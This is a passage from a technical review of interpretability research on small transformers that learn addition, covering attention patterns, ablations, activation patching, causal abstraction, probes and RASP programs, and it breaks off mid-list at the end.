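Inserting copies of a matched pair into a string doesn't change the correct next token. But if each pair left something behind, it would accumulate with every copy and eventually drown out the information about the unmatched bracket.

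A network that meets this condition can also solve the task if it has a suitable MLP. The condition doesn't require any head to attend to the unmatched bracket. Uniform attention, which puts equal weight on every token, is enough because matched brackets cancel out and what is left identifies the unmatched ones. Wen and colleagues confirmed this by training models with attention fixed to be uniform, which reached over 99% accuracy. They also proved that two transformers that compute different functions can have identical values in one of their weight matrices, so inspecting a single matrix is no safer than inspecting attention patterns.

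Ordinary training produced varied patterns too. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models from 40 random starts, and all were at least 97% accurate on bracket strings like those in training. They measured the difference between two attention patterns by summing the squared differences between their entries. On a test string, the average difference between models was 2.27 without position information and 2.20 with it, not far below the 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. But when they fixed the first layer to encode only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24.

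In the adders, coupled positions also give the attention layer a clean description of each token, so they may narrow the range of patterns that training finds in the same way. If so, a trained adder would resemble a design built on the same labels partly because the labels leave few other patterns to find. Cho and colleagues show the two-head pattern for a single model. Repeating the comparison over many random starts, with and without coupled positions, would show how much of the resemblance comes from the labels.

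Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine one component in isolation, and they say their criticism doesn't contradict work that traces whole circuits. Cho and colleagues published their comparison the following year and don't discuss the result. More recent work has raised a similar problem for whole algorithms. For example, Sun and Toneva hand-coded transformers that do the same task by sorting or by counting.

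The bracket result applies only partly to one-layer adders. Some of the variation may come from imperfect methods, since the trained bracket models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. More importantly, uniform attention can't work in a one-layer adder, at least without normalization layers. It would add up the digit parts and the position parts of the tokens' vectors separately, so the network couldn't distinguish 653 + 049 from 935 + 046, just like a network without position information. A one-layer adder therefore has to weight tokens differently, so the task itself produces some resemblance to the design. Deeper adders have more freedom because an early layer can combine digits with their positions before later heads use them.

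## Switching components off and swapping their activations in trained adders

Attention patterns show where a head gets its information, but researchers have to remove or change that information to find out whether the model needs it. Quirke and Barez (2023) did this in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* with a one-layer, three-head model that adds five-digit numbers. The model has no shared column labels and writes its answer in the usual order, leading digit first, which rules out the carry test used in the hand-written two-head design.

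### An adder limited to three columns

From the equals sign on, each head attends to the two operand digits of one column and moves one column to the right at every step, which makes a "double staircase" on the attention map. The heads are offset, so just before the model writes the thousands digit, one attends to the thousands column, another to the hundreds and another to the tens. Quirke and Barez propose that the heads supply the last digit of the thousands column's sum, whether the hundreds column produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither, and whether the tens column produces a carry. The MLP would then use this combination, one of 10 × 3 × 2 = 60, to look up the answer digit.

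Quirke and Barez describe the work on each answer digit as a separate stream. The training curves support this, since the model learns the digits at different speeds and learns the leading one, which is always 0 or 1, much faster than the rest. The ablations support it less than they seem to. Quirke and Barez zeroed the residual stream at one token position at a time and measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token. The average loss was 0.07 at the eleven positions before the equals sign and between 0.32 and 1.18 at the next six. When they ablated all the heads at one of those six positions, usually only one answer digit was wrong. At the position that produces the ten-thousands digit, for example, 97 wrong answers had an error in that digit alone, and the next most common error pattern occurred 7 times.

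In a one-layer transformer, what the components write at a position can affect only the token predicted at that position, because no later layer can move it elsewhere. Any one-layer adder would therefore give much the same result, whatever method it uses.

Ablating single heads is more informative. On sums without carries, replacing the output of the current column's head with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. An appendix gives 4.7 instead of 3.7, which leads to the same conclusion. Guessing uniformly among ten digits would give a loss of about 2.3, so the ablated model assigns high probability to wrong digits. On sums in general, the current column's head matters most, followed by the head for the next column down and then the head for the column below that. This ranking matches how often each column changes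 the answer.

These tests show that the model needs the heads and suggest a division of labour, but they don't show that each head computes the quantity assigned to it. Quirke and Barez acknowledge that they have not tested the MLP's lookup experimentally. They chose three heads because that made the patterns easiest to read. With two heads, one attends to several pairs of digits at once, and with four, two follow the same staircase.

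Quirke and Barez's best evidence for their proposed method is a failure they predicted from it. The model should handle a carry that passes through one column summing to 9, as in 45 + 55, but not a longer cascade. In 555 + 446 = 1001, the thousands digit depends on the units column, three columns down, and no head attends that far when the model produces that digit. The pseudocode in their appendix gives 0001 for this sum. They tested such cascades and found the high loss they expected. Qiu and colleagues later saw the same three-column window in their own one-layer adder.

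Quirke and Barez also trained a model from a different random start, with a different optimizer and answers that begin with a plus sign. Ablating its components suggested that it performs the same tasks and has the same weakness, although an automated search could not identify the purpose of some components.

### Answers that are wrong by exactly one

Kruthoff learned more from ablation by examining the wrong answers. Kruthoff trained six models from different random starts on three-digit sums with totals below 1,000, and all six reached perfect accuracy. The models have two layers with two heads each, and they produce all the answer digits at once, so no digit can depend on one already written.

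With the last MLP zeroed, digits that needed no incoming carry were still right about 90% of the time or more. Digits that needed one were right at most 14% of the time, but adding 1 to them made 86% to 100% of them correct, so the ablated models were still summing each column and leaving out the carry. In one model, removing about 86 of the MLP's 128 neurons eliminated carrying but left carry-free sums intact.

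With the most important second-layer head ablated, digits that needed a carry still got it, but many others got one too. In carry-free sums, the hundreds digit was right 52% of the time and one too high 48% of the time. Kruthoff concludes that this "decision head" helps determine where a carry belongs and that the MLP adds it. The percentages are averages over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.38, so some models may have added the extra 1 almost always and others almost never.

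An error of exactly one is much better evidence of a missing carry than a rise in loss, because few other faults would cause it. However, the longest carry cascade in these sums runs from the units through the tens to the hundreds, so the experiment can't show how a model would handle a longer one.

### A carry with three values

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) added a second layer to handle longer cascades. The paper is now titled *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, and its July 2026 revision covers 46 models. The only one-layer adder among them makes 12,621 errors per million sums (1.26%). The three-column method would get 1.35% of five-digit sums with random digits wrong, so cascades could explain nearly all of those errors if the test sums were random. The two-layer five-digit models made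 no errors in a million sums.

The algorithm that Quirke and colleagues attribute to the two-layer models is their left-to-right method with three labels per column. The labels are carry states: yes (1), no (0) and, for a column that sums to 9, uncertain (U). Combining an uncertain state with the state of the column below settles it. For 555 + 448 = 1003, the states work out as follows:

| Column | Digit sum | State | State after combining | Carry in | Answer digit |
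|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 8 = 13 | yes | yes | 0 | 3 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 = 9 | uncertain | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 = 9 | uncertain | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | no digits, 0 | no | no | 1 | 1 |

If the second operand is 443, the units state is no, both uncertain columns become no as well, and the answer is 0998.

The task requires exactly three states, because nothing else about a column affects the columns above it. Any accurate method that passes information up column by column must therefore distinguish at least these three states, so it would not be surprising if different models learned them.

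Quirke and colleagues arrived at this rule, with its three-valued state, on their third attempt. They first supposed that the two-layer model did the same calculations as the one-layer model, only more accurately, but too few components were active before the leading digit to work it out that way. Next they supposed that the model stored each column's full sum, from 0 to 18, but this did not explain some of the components the model needed. They got the idea of three states partly from the activations. When they plotted the outputs of certain heads along the main directions of variation, the sums fell into three clusters that matched the states. They also ran the finished algorithm as an ordinary program on a million sums without an error, which shows that the algorithm is correct but not that the model uses it.

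This history limits the claim that trained adders resemble hand-designed ones. The two-head adder is a construction with its own proof, and a trained model may or may not match it. Quirke and colleagues revised the three-valued algorithm until it fitted trained models and then tested it on trained models, so some agreement was built in. Passing the tests can show that the algorithm describes the models accurately, but not that training rediscovered a design people had already made for transformers. The arithmetic itself is older. Chip designers sort columns the same way in carry-lookahead adders, where a column can kill, propagate or generate a carry. The arrangement of the steps comes from the trained models, that is, which components do each step and at which tokens.

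### One skeleton in 27 models

A fairer test of the description uses models it was not based on. The 46 models handle numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Some only add, some only subtract, and "mixed" models do both. Twenty-nine of them (13 adders, 14 mixed models and 2 subtractors) made fewer than 10 errors per million on each operation they had learned. Quirke and colleagues found the same basic method in all 27 of the accurate models that add. These models work out carry states for the columns, compute each column's digit sum when it is time to output that column's answer digit, and combine the two.

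They searched for the algorithm node by node, where a node is one attention head or MLP at one token position. For each step of the algorithm, they wrote down the conditions a node would have to meet. For example, a node that computes the carry state of the hundreds column must attend to both hundreds digits. It must be at or after the second of those digits in the sequence, and it must compute the state by the time the model predicts the leading answer digit. Ablating it should cause errors in the answer digits that depend on that state. They then used a program to look for nodes that met these conditions.

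The search found the skeleton in all 27 models, but three facts make this result less impressive. The models are not all independent, because ten of the mixed models started from the weights of a trained adder and so already had its circuit. The other 17 started from random weights. The search also accepted any head at any suitable position, which made a match easier to find. Finally, any accurate model that writes the top digit first needs part of the skeleton, because that digit can depend on every column.

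The accuracy figures also can't rule out rare errors. A model that makes no errors in a million sums could still, at the 95% confidence level, have a true error rate of up to 3.7 per million. Long cascades are far rarer than that, since a million random 13-digit sums would contain, on average, only 0.27 carries that pass through seven or more columns.

The models share this skeleton but differ in many details. One six-digit adder computes the carry states in no particular order: the hundreds and tens at one token, then the thousands, then the tens again along with the units, and finally the two highest columns. The second calculation for the tens is redundant. Two heads share each digit sum, and other heads compute a yes-or-no carry that the algorithm doesn't need. Four accurate six-digit adders used 28, 29, 31 and 35 heads, counting a head once for each position where it matters, but all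 four used 17 MLPs. Longer training can shrink the circuit. A five-digit adder trained for 15,000 steps used 30 heads, and one trained from the same seed for 40,000 steps used 22.

The division of work between attention and MLPs also depends on the architecture. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares four types of feedforward layer in small transformers on a task called add-7. The experimenters took pairs of inputs that require different operations at a given digit and swapped one component's output at that position. In most cases, swapping the attention output changed the predicted digit more often than swapping the feedforward output, but at the hundreds digit the feedforward output had the larger effect in three of the four architectures. So a claim that heads do one job and MLPs another may hold for only some digits and some types of layer.

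### Swapping carries between sums

Ablating a node in a two-layer model can affect several answer digits, and which digits are affected helps show what the node does. In their main five-digit example, Quirke and colleagues ablated a head at the last digit of the second operand. This caused errors in the four highest answer digits but not in the tens or units. That pattern would be expected if the head helps compute whether the tens column sends a carry, because the carry can affect only the hundreds digit and those above it.

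Switching a node off doesn't show what it computes, so the researchers turned to activation patching. Suppose a node represents whether the units column produces a carry. Replacing its output on 555 + 448 with its output on 555 + 443 should change the carry from yes to no without changing the units digit. The model should then answer 0993, which is wrong for both sums.

A swap also needs a matched control, because two sums that differ in a carry differ in their digits too. Here the control could be 555 + 449, which has a different units digit but the same carry state. If the node holds only the carry state, replacing its output with the one from this sum should leave the answer at 1003. Quirke and colleagues used matched controls to confirm that the nodes that produce and combine carries play the expected role in the models they examined closely.

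Two other experiments show how much the choice of problems matters. In *MIB*, the carry in two-digit sums seemed to emerge in the middle layers of a language model, but the carry and the tens digit of the answer always changed together in the sums chosen for the swaps, so the activations probably held the tens digit. With randomly chosen sums, the supposed carry failed the test completely. Poorly matched problems can also hide a real carry. In a multiplication model studied in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), patching in an average activation from problems with the desired carry gave the predicted digit only about 10% of the time, because the average mixed the carry with differences in the column sums. Matching the problems one by one raised the rate to between 85% and 95%.

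Patching also revealed a step that few people would design. To write the hundreds digit, the five-digit adder needs the carry from the tens column. It has already computed this at the last operand digit by combining the tens and units columns, but a later head recalculates the state of the tens column from the two tens digits. The model uses the earlier result only where the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the model learned the direct calculation early in training, since it is right about 90% of the time, and learned later to use the better, combined result. In the same worked examples, swapping activations along single connections showed that several routes deliver the same carry.

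They also tested how the last step, which combines the digit sum with the carry, responds to intermediate values. If v₀ is the carry input from a sum without a carry and v₁ the input from a sum with one, the experimenter can feed in

(1 − t)v₀ + t v₁

and raise t from 0 to 1. A component that treated the carry as a quantity would respond gradually. Quirke and colleagues found a step function in adders of five sizes and in a mixed model: the output stays the same up to some value of t and then switches. The combining step thus treats the carry as a yes-or-no signal. Any model that picks the highest-scoring digit will switch abruptly at some point, though, so the result is informative only if the scores behind the choice jump too. It also doesn't single out the three-valued algorithm, because the MLP of the two-head design has flat stretches as well.

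### Keeping only the mapped nodes

To test whether the mapped nodes are sufficient, an experimenter ablates all the others and measures how much accuracy remains. A five-digit adder with a sign in its answer has 19 token positions, each with six heads and two MLPs, for a total of 152 nodes. The model kept 0.94 of its accuracy with only the 48 mapped nodes intact, compared with 0.00 when random sets of nodes were kept instead.

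The random sets are a weak baseline. Even if only six nodes were essential, a random set of 48 would include all six less than once in a thousand tries. A harder baseline would keep the nodes that write the answer digits and choose the rest at random, which would test the mapped carry nodes more directly.

Under a harsher form of ablation, the mapped nodes kept only 0.62 of the model's accuracy. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain why such scores can diverge. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. Replacing an activation with its average removes only what varies between inputs, while replacing it with an activation from another input also adds information about the wrong problem. In an adder, the average of a carry signal lies between "carry" and "no carry",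 but an activation from another sum may contain a definite wrong carry. The same set of nodes can therefore work when activations are averaged and fail when they are swapped.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit's score depends on the researchers' method as well as the circuit, so the adder's two scores measure different things. The score of 0.94 shows that the mapped nodes can do most of the addition when the other nodes provide no information about the sum. The score of 0.62 suggests that some mapped nodes still read from unmapped ones, so the map doesn't fully isolate the computation.

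### Backups that single ablations miss

The sufficiency test also showed that the search had missed some heads used for subtraction in the mixed models. Subtraction requires passing borrows between columns much as addition requires passing carries, and these models reuse much of the addition circuit. In one that started with 48 useful nodes from a trained adder, 42 of them still helped with addition and 40 helped with subtractions that have a positive answer. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the mapped nodes of a mixed model, subtraction broke down. Accuracy returned once they restored about ten heads in the last layer that the map had left out. These heads were delivering the borrow redundantly.

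Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the underlying problem with an example. Suppose a component C works if either A or B does. Ablating A alone changes nothing because B still works, and the same is true in reverse. A search for nodes whose removal causes damage will therefore miss both. If the experimenter then keeps only the nodes the search found, C fails because A and B are both missing. Starting from an altered input and restoring A or B one at a time would reveal each of them.

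If C instead needs both A and B, ablating either one causes damage, but restoring only one has no effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore combine the two kinds of intervention in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They also prove that the smallest circuit able to reproduce a model's behaviour needs only one member of each redundant group, so a proposed circuit for an adder can pass the sufficiency test and still omit backup routes for carries.

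*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found such backups in GPT-2 small, an early language model, when it had to complete a sentence with the right name. The paper's proposed circuit came within 13% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. But when the researchers removed the heads that supply the name, other heads took over. They therefore added two criteria to *faithfulness*, which requires the circuit to perform like the full model. *Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when the same parts are missing from both, and *minimality* requires the circuit to have no unnecessary parts.

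*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the same task. Removing the three main heads changed the model's preference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head when components of the intact model are measured one at a time. They therefore remove the known heads first, then ablate each remaining head to find those that have become more important. This method scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

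In an adder, the same procedure would switch off the heads known to deliver a carry and look for others that then become important. This matters for comparisons with hand-written designs, which usually have only one part for each job. A trained model may contain everything in the design plus several spare routes, and switching off one component at a time can make both the main route and its spares look unimportant.

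Some trained components have no counterpart in the algorithm. The mixed models compute something at the first digit of a problem, before the operation or the second number appears. A leading 8 or 9 makes a positive answer more likely, and the models use this clue even though it is sometimes wrong and makes a very low loss harder to reach.

Quirke and colleagues studied only four models in depth, each from a single random seed, so the evidence from patching is much narrower than the search across 27 models. They also did not find a head that selects the deciding digit. In 555 + 448, the units column decides every carry because the tens and hundreds columns both sum to 9. A head that attended directly to the deciding column, the nearest lower one that doesn't sum to 9, could settle a cascade of any length in one step. Without such a head, the models must combine states across several nodes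 to get the information past the columns that sum to 9. This step separates the three-valued algorithm from the three-column method, and the experiments support it mainly through the behaviour of groups of nodes.

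## Values a model holds but does not use, and circuits that are not unique

Quirke and colleagues needed patching to check that their models relied on the three carry states, because activations often contain quantities that no later step uses. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) reports a clear case of this in small transformers trained to give a number's digits in another base.

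### A digit in another base

The model gets a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, counted from 0 at the units. It has to give digit D of N written in base B, as a two-digit decimal number. The textbook formula is

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, B^D is 16, the quotient 255/16 is 15.94, rounding down gives 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. The units digit is 15 as well, since 255 = 15 × 16 + 15.

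Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starts. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B held out of training.

They then used linear probes to look for each step of the formula and scored each probe by R², the share of a quantity's variation that the probe predicts, where 1 is perfect. At the token for D, the probe for B^D reached 1.00 after the first layer, and the probes for the rounded and unrounded quotients reached 0.96 after the third. The final answer was easiest to read at the output positions after the last layer, with an R² of 0.94. The quantities appear in roughly the order in which a person would compute them.

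### What a probe finds without any training

A high R² means little without a baseline, and Darade and Thorat used two. The first, a linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D, reached only 0.25 for B^D, 0.50 for the quotient and 0.33 for the answer, so the networks do make these quantities easier to read. The second was the same networks with their initial random weights, which already showed much of this improvement. In some cases the probes worked nearly as well before training as after. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one for B^D after the first layer, and 89% for the answer at the output, but never more than 33% for the quotient at the token for D.

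A probe can recover a quotient from a random network because random attention still mixes the tokens of N and B into the vector at D, random MLPs form nonlinear combinations of them, and the probe can weight all 384 entries of the result freely. Recovery was also easier because the data included only ten bases, so B^D took only a few dozen values, and the same values appeared in both the examples used to fit a probe and those used to score it.

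Carries are even easier to read by accident. The carry into a column is 1 exactly when the digits to its right, taken as two whole numbers, add up to at least the next power of ten. In 653 + 049, the hundreds column receives a carry because 53 + 49 = 102. This is a threshold on

10 × 5 + 3 + 10 × 4 + 9,

a weighted sum of the digits, which is just what a linear probe computes. The same holds for a cascade of any length. Wherever the digits' values are linearly readable, a probe can therefore work out the carry itself, even if the model never does. A carry probe needs both of Darade and Thorat's baselines, and the raw digits alone may already give a perfect score.

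*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already given a more general warning about probes. In its controlled tests on language tasks, probes recovered a property with high accuracy even though the task did not require it.

### What the output reads from the token for D

If the model followed the formula, the output positions might fetch the quotient from the token for D, where it is easiest to read. Darade and Thorat first blocked the output's attention to that token. Blocking it in every layer cut accuracy to 32%. Blocking only the fifth to tenth layers barely changed accuracy, while blocking the second to tenth cut it to 35%. The output therefore depends mainly on what it reads from that token in the early layers. Because the quotient is already decodable there, this experiment can't show whether the output reads the quotient or something else.

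Darade and Thorat separated the possibilities by patching. For each problem that a model got right, they chose three "donor" problems, each with a different answer and each differing from the original in only one of N, B and D. They replaced what the output positions read from the token for D with what those positions would have read in the donor problem, and left everything else unchanged. Suppose the original is N = 255, B = 16, D = 1, and the donor has N = 100. The donor's quotient is 6.25, so a model that passes the quotient along this route should answer 06 instead of 15.

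| Donor differs in | Answers that stayed the same | Answers that became the donor's |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The route carries D but nothing about N or B that affects the answer, so it carries neither the quotient nor B^D, which changes with B. A five-layer model gave nearly identical figures.

Darade and Thorat also searched for a small circuit, working backwards from the output and keeping only the connections between token positions whose removal clearly hurt accuracy. The circuits kept 28% of the possible connections and were still right 93.40% of the time. In these circuits, N, B and D reach the output by mostly separate routes and meet only there. Of the 18 connections that appeared in any of the three models' circuits, 17 appeared in all three.

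They show only that the token for D does not supply the quotient. They did not work out what happens at the output positions, which receive N, B and D and could compute the quotient themselves, so the model may still use the formula. They suggest that the token for D might hold an unused quotient because every token position shares the same MLP weights, so a calculation that is useful at the output may also run at the token for D.

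### When a network implements an algorithm

Patching tests one route or component at a time. Causal abstraction extends the idea to a whole algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables that depend on one another, such as digit sums, carries and answer digits, and assign each variable a part of the network. They then patch activations from a source input s into the run on a base input b, and give the matching variable in the algorithm its value from s. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

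network(b, part from s) = algorithm(b, variable from s)

for all such swaps. The share of swaps for which the two sides agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. The carry swap that should turn 17 + 25 = 42 into 32 is one example.

Méloux and colleagues checked whether only one algorithm can pass this demanding test, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

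The search found 85 circuits within this one network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 536 ways to assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons that fit their activations. Méloux and colleagues then started from two candidate algorithms instead and tested them by swapping values. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered these numbers, though the decline levelled off after four gates.

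It's hard to say what this implies for adders. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. An adder must get several digits right on a vast number of problems, which should eliminate many more candidates. But an adder is also much larger, and nobody can enumerate its circuits. The experiment shows that an algorithm can pass the tests without being the only one that does, but it doesn't estimate how many would fit a trained adder.

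### Different circuits, perhaps the same method

Many of these explanations differ only in where they place a computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same kind of difference in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits' connections differed between kinds of token, and also between repeated runs on the same kind. But connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most conditions shared kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

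They also trained small transformers on a task that requires two different rules, and their method detected two mechanisms. Its failure to find a difference in the copying task is therefore informative.

Some of the variation among trained adders may also come from the circuit search rather than the models. For example, Quirke and colleagues' accurate six-digit models used different numbers of heads. But whether circuits are interchangeable needs to be tested in each case, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

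Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The score of 0.94 for the mapped nodes of the five-digit adder came from keeping whole nodes, so it supports the choice of nodes more than the proposed connections between them.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

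A variable such as a carry need not sit in one neuron or one head. Researchers therefore often apply an invertible map φ to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates and map the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_b) with some coordinates taken from φ(h_s)).

Here h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and source inputs. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains φ so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted output. Usually φ is a rotation.

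*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any invertible function, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, with every swap succeeding. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

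The reason is that the map can act as a lookup table. If no information is lost, the activations identify the base and source inputs exactly. After a swap, the mixed coordinates generally describe a state that the network never reaches by itself, so φ⁻¹ can carry out the algorithm itself by sending them to any activation that yields the answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice, using flexible nonlinear maps on language models that had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. But with linear maps, a 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

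One response is therefore to allow only simple maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, agree that a claim of implementation always depends on which maps are allowed. They think such claims can still be useful despite the theorem, because a good explanation must also predict what a system does on new inputs. A contrived map that fits known cases is unlikely to do this. The name experiment supports their view, since accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data.

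But an ordinary test set isn't enough. The flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, even in random networks, and fresh random sums would be the equivalent for an adder. A better test would fit the map on sums with short carry cascades and try it on sums with longer ones.

### A false carry from a linear map

Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the carry in two-digit sums in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations had failed to locate a carry there, but a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, produced swaps that changed the tens digit as a carry should.

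A simplified version shows how such a map can mislead. Let p be a coordinate that is +1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one. Let q be an unrelated coordinate, normally near 0, that raises the answer by ten when it is large and lowers it by ten when it is very negative. Now use the map

(p, q) → (q + kp, p)

with some large k, and swap only the first new coordinate. Mapping back leaves p at its base value and gives

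q′ = q_s + k(p_s − p_b).

If both sums carry, or neither does, the bracket is 0 and the answer stays the same. If only the base carries, q drops by about 2k and the answer falls by ten, as the carry hypothesis predicts. But the link between p and q comes from the map, and p may never influence q in the model itself.

Sutter and colleagues found that, in Llama, the direction that separates the sums is at right angles to the one that changes the answer. Removing both directions lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly depended on them. They could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no correct account of addition would predict. The small drop in accuracy doesn't rule out that the model uses a carry, because other components can compensate for the removed directions and the model may represent a carry nonlinearly.

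Even without a trained map, a swap can create activations that the model wouldn't produce on any real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions do this, and that the resulting activations are sometimes harmless but sometimes trigger pathways that are normally dormant. There is still no general way to identify the harmful cases, although comparing patched activations with natural ones shows how much they differ.

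A hypothesis can also score perfectly while specifying almost nothing about how the model computes its answer. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and compared several hypotheses about its twelve layers. A hypothesis with the complete sum as its only variable matched perfectly at every layer because it specifies no intermediate steps. Among hypotheses in which the model adds two numbers first, the one that starts with the first two matched best, but it was only partly right in the middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the model's internal state in those layers depends on the input, so one algorithm may describe it on some sums and another on the rest.

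### Controls for a trained adder

A trained one-layer model might use the hand-written carry test, which depends on the answer digit just written, or it might work out the carry from the operands alone. Both methods give the same result when the answer so far is correct, but they can differ after an error. In 653 + 049 = 2070, where the answer is written units first, an experimenter can change the tens digit from 0 to 9 before the model writes the hundreds digit. The hand-written method then computes 5 + 4 − 9 = 0, finds no carry, and writes 6. A model that works out the carry from 53 + 49 still writes 7. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals or an alignment map.

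Donors for patches inside the model should differ in one relevant quantity at a time, as Darade and Thorat's did. In the same sum, the designed carry head outputs 5 + 4 + 0 = 9. Patching in its output from a column with operand digits 3 and 6 and answer digit 0 should leave the hundreds digit at 7, since that total is also 9. Patching in its output from a column of zeros should change the digit to 6. If the first patch also changes the answer, the head is passing on something other than the designed total.

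Any claim that relies on a trained map also needs negative controls. Researchers should choose the class of maps in advance, then run the same procedure on an untrained network and with a deliberately false algorithm, such as one in which a carry adds 2 to the next column. If these controls score as well as the real claim, the score reflects the map's flexibility and is not evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm. Removing the supposed carry should also reduce accuracy on sums that need one, although redundant heads can hide the effect. Since a single search may return one of many adequate circuits, researchers should repeat it and test whether the resulting circuits are interchangeable before describing two adders as different.

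Existing work on adders meets some of these demands. Quirke and colleagues made their swaps without a trained map that could have supplied the carry itself, and they rejected their earlier accounts, which shows that a hypothesis could fail. But they did not search for other algorithms that would pass the same tests.

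## Compiling programs into transformers and extracting programs from trained ones

Quirke and colleagues had to think of each algorithm before they could test it. Researchers can also compare trained models with designs by compiling a program into transformer weights, which gives them a network whose algorithm they know, or by trying to extract a readable program from a trained network. Both approaches use versions of RASP, the small language behind the hand-written adder. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021).

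### Column addition in six lines

A RASP program works on sequences that hold one value per token. *Select* takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a test, and marks, for each query, the positions whose keys pass the test. *Aggregate* averages the values at the marked positions, or gives 0 if there are none. A select and an aggregate together correspond to an attention head, with the marks as its attention pattern. Element-wise operations, such as adding two sequences, treat each position separately and correspond to MLPs. Another operation, *selector_width*, counts the marked positions.

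Suppose each token comes with its label from coupled positions and its digit value, which is 0 for anything that isn't a digit. If each position can select only itself and earlier ones, this program adds two numbers in the padded and reversed format:

```
new   = select(label, label - 1, ==)
done  = select(label, label, ==)
S     = aggregate(new, digit) * selector_width(new)
T     = aggregate(done, digit) * selector_width(done)
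carry = 1 if T - 2 * digit >= 9 else 0
next  = (S + carry) mod 10
```

Just before the 7 in 653 + 049 = 2070, the first line marks the 6 and the 0 of the hundreds column. Their average of 3 times their count of 2 gives S = 6. The second line marks the three digits of the tens column, so T = 9. Subtracting the answer digit 0 twice leaves 9, which means there is a carry, so the next digit is 6 + 1 = 7.

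The first four lines are the two heads of the hand-written adder, and the last two are its MLP. The adder doesn't need to count, because it also attends to the start marker and multiplies by fixed numbers. The labels align the two operands. RASP itself supplies only tokens and their positions, so without labels a program would have to work out where the second operand starts and which positions belong to the same column.

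Writing a program for a task puts an upper limit on the layers and heads the task needs, but a trained model may still do the task differently. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer model to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. The model reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns like those of their program, but they had trained it to match the patterns as well as the answers. The similarity varied across their tasks. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the trained model's attention only partly matched the program's when reversing a string.

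### Short programs and longer sums

RASP can express operations that would be hard for a transformer to learn, such as halving a position number. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) therefore defined a stricter dialect, RASP-L, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* Its ordinary values are small whole numbers. A program can compare positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on them. Like RASP, RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

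Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on a task will probably handle longer inputs too if:

- a single set of weights can do the task at every length;
- a RASP-L program can express that solution;
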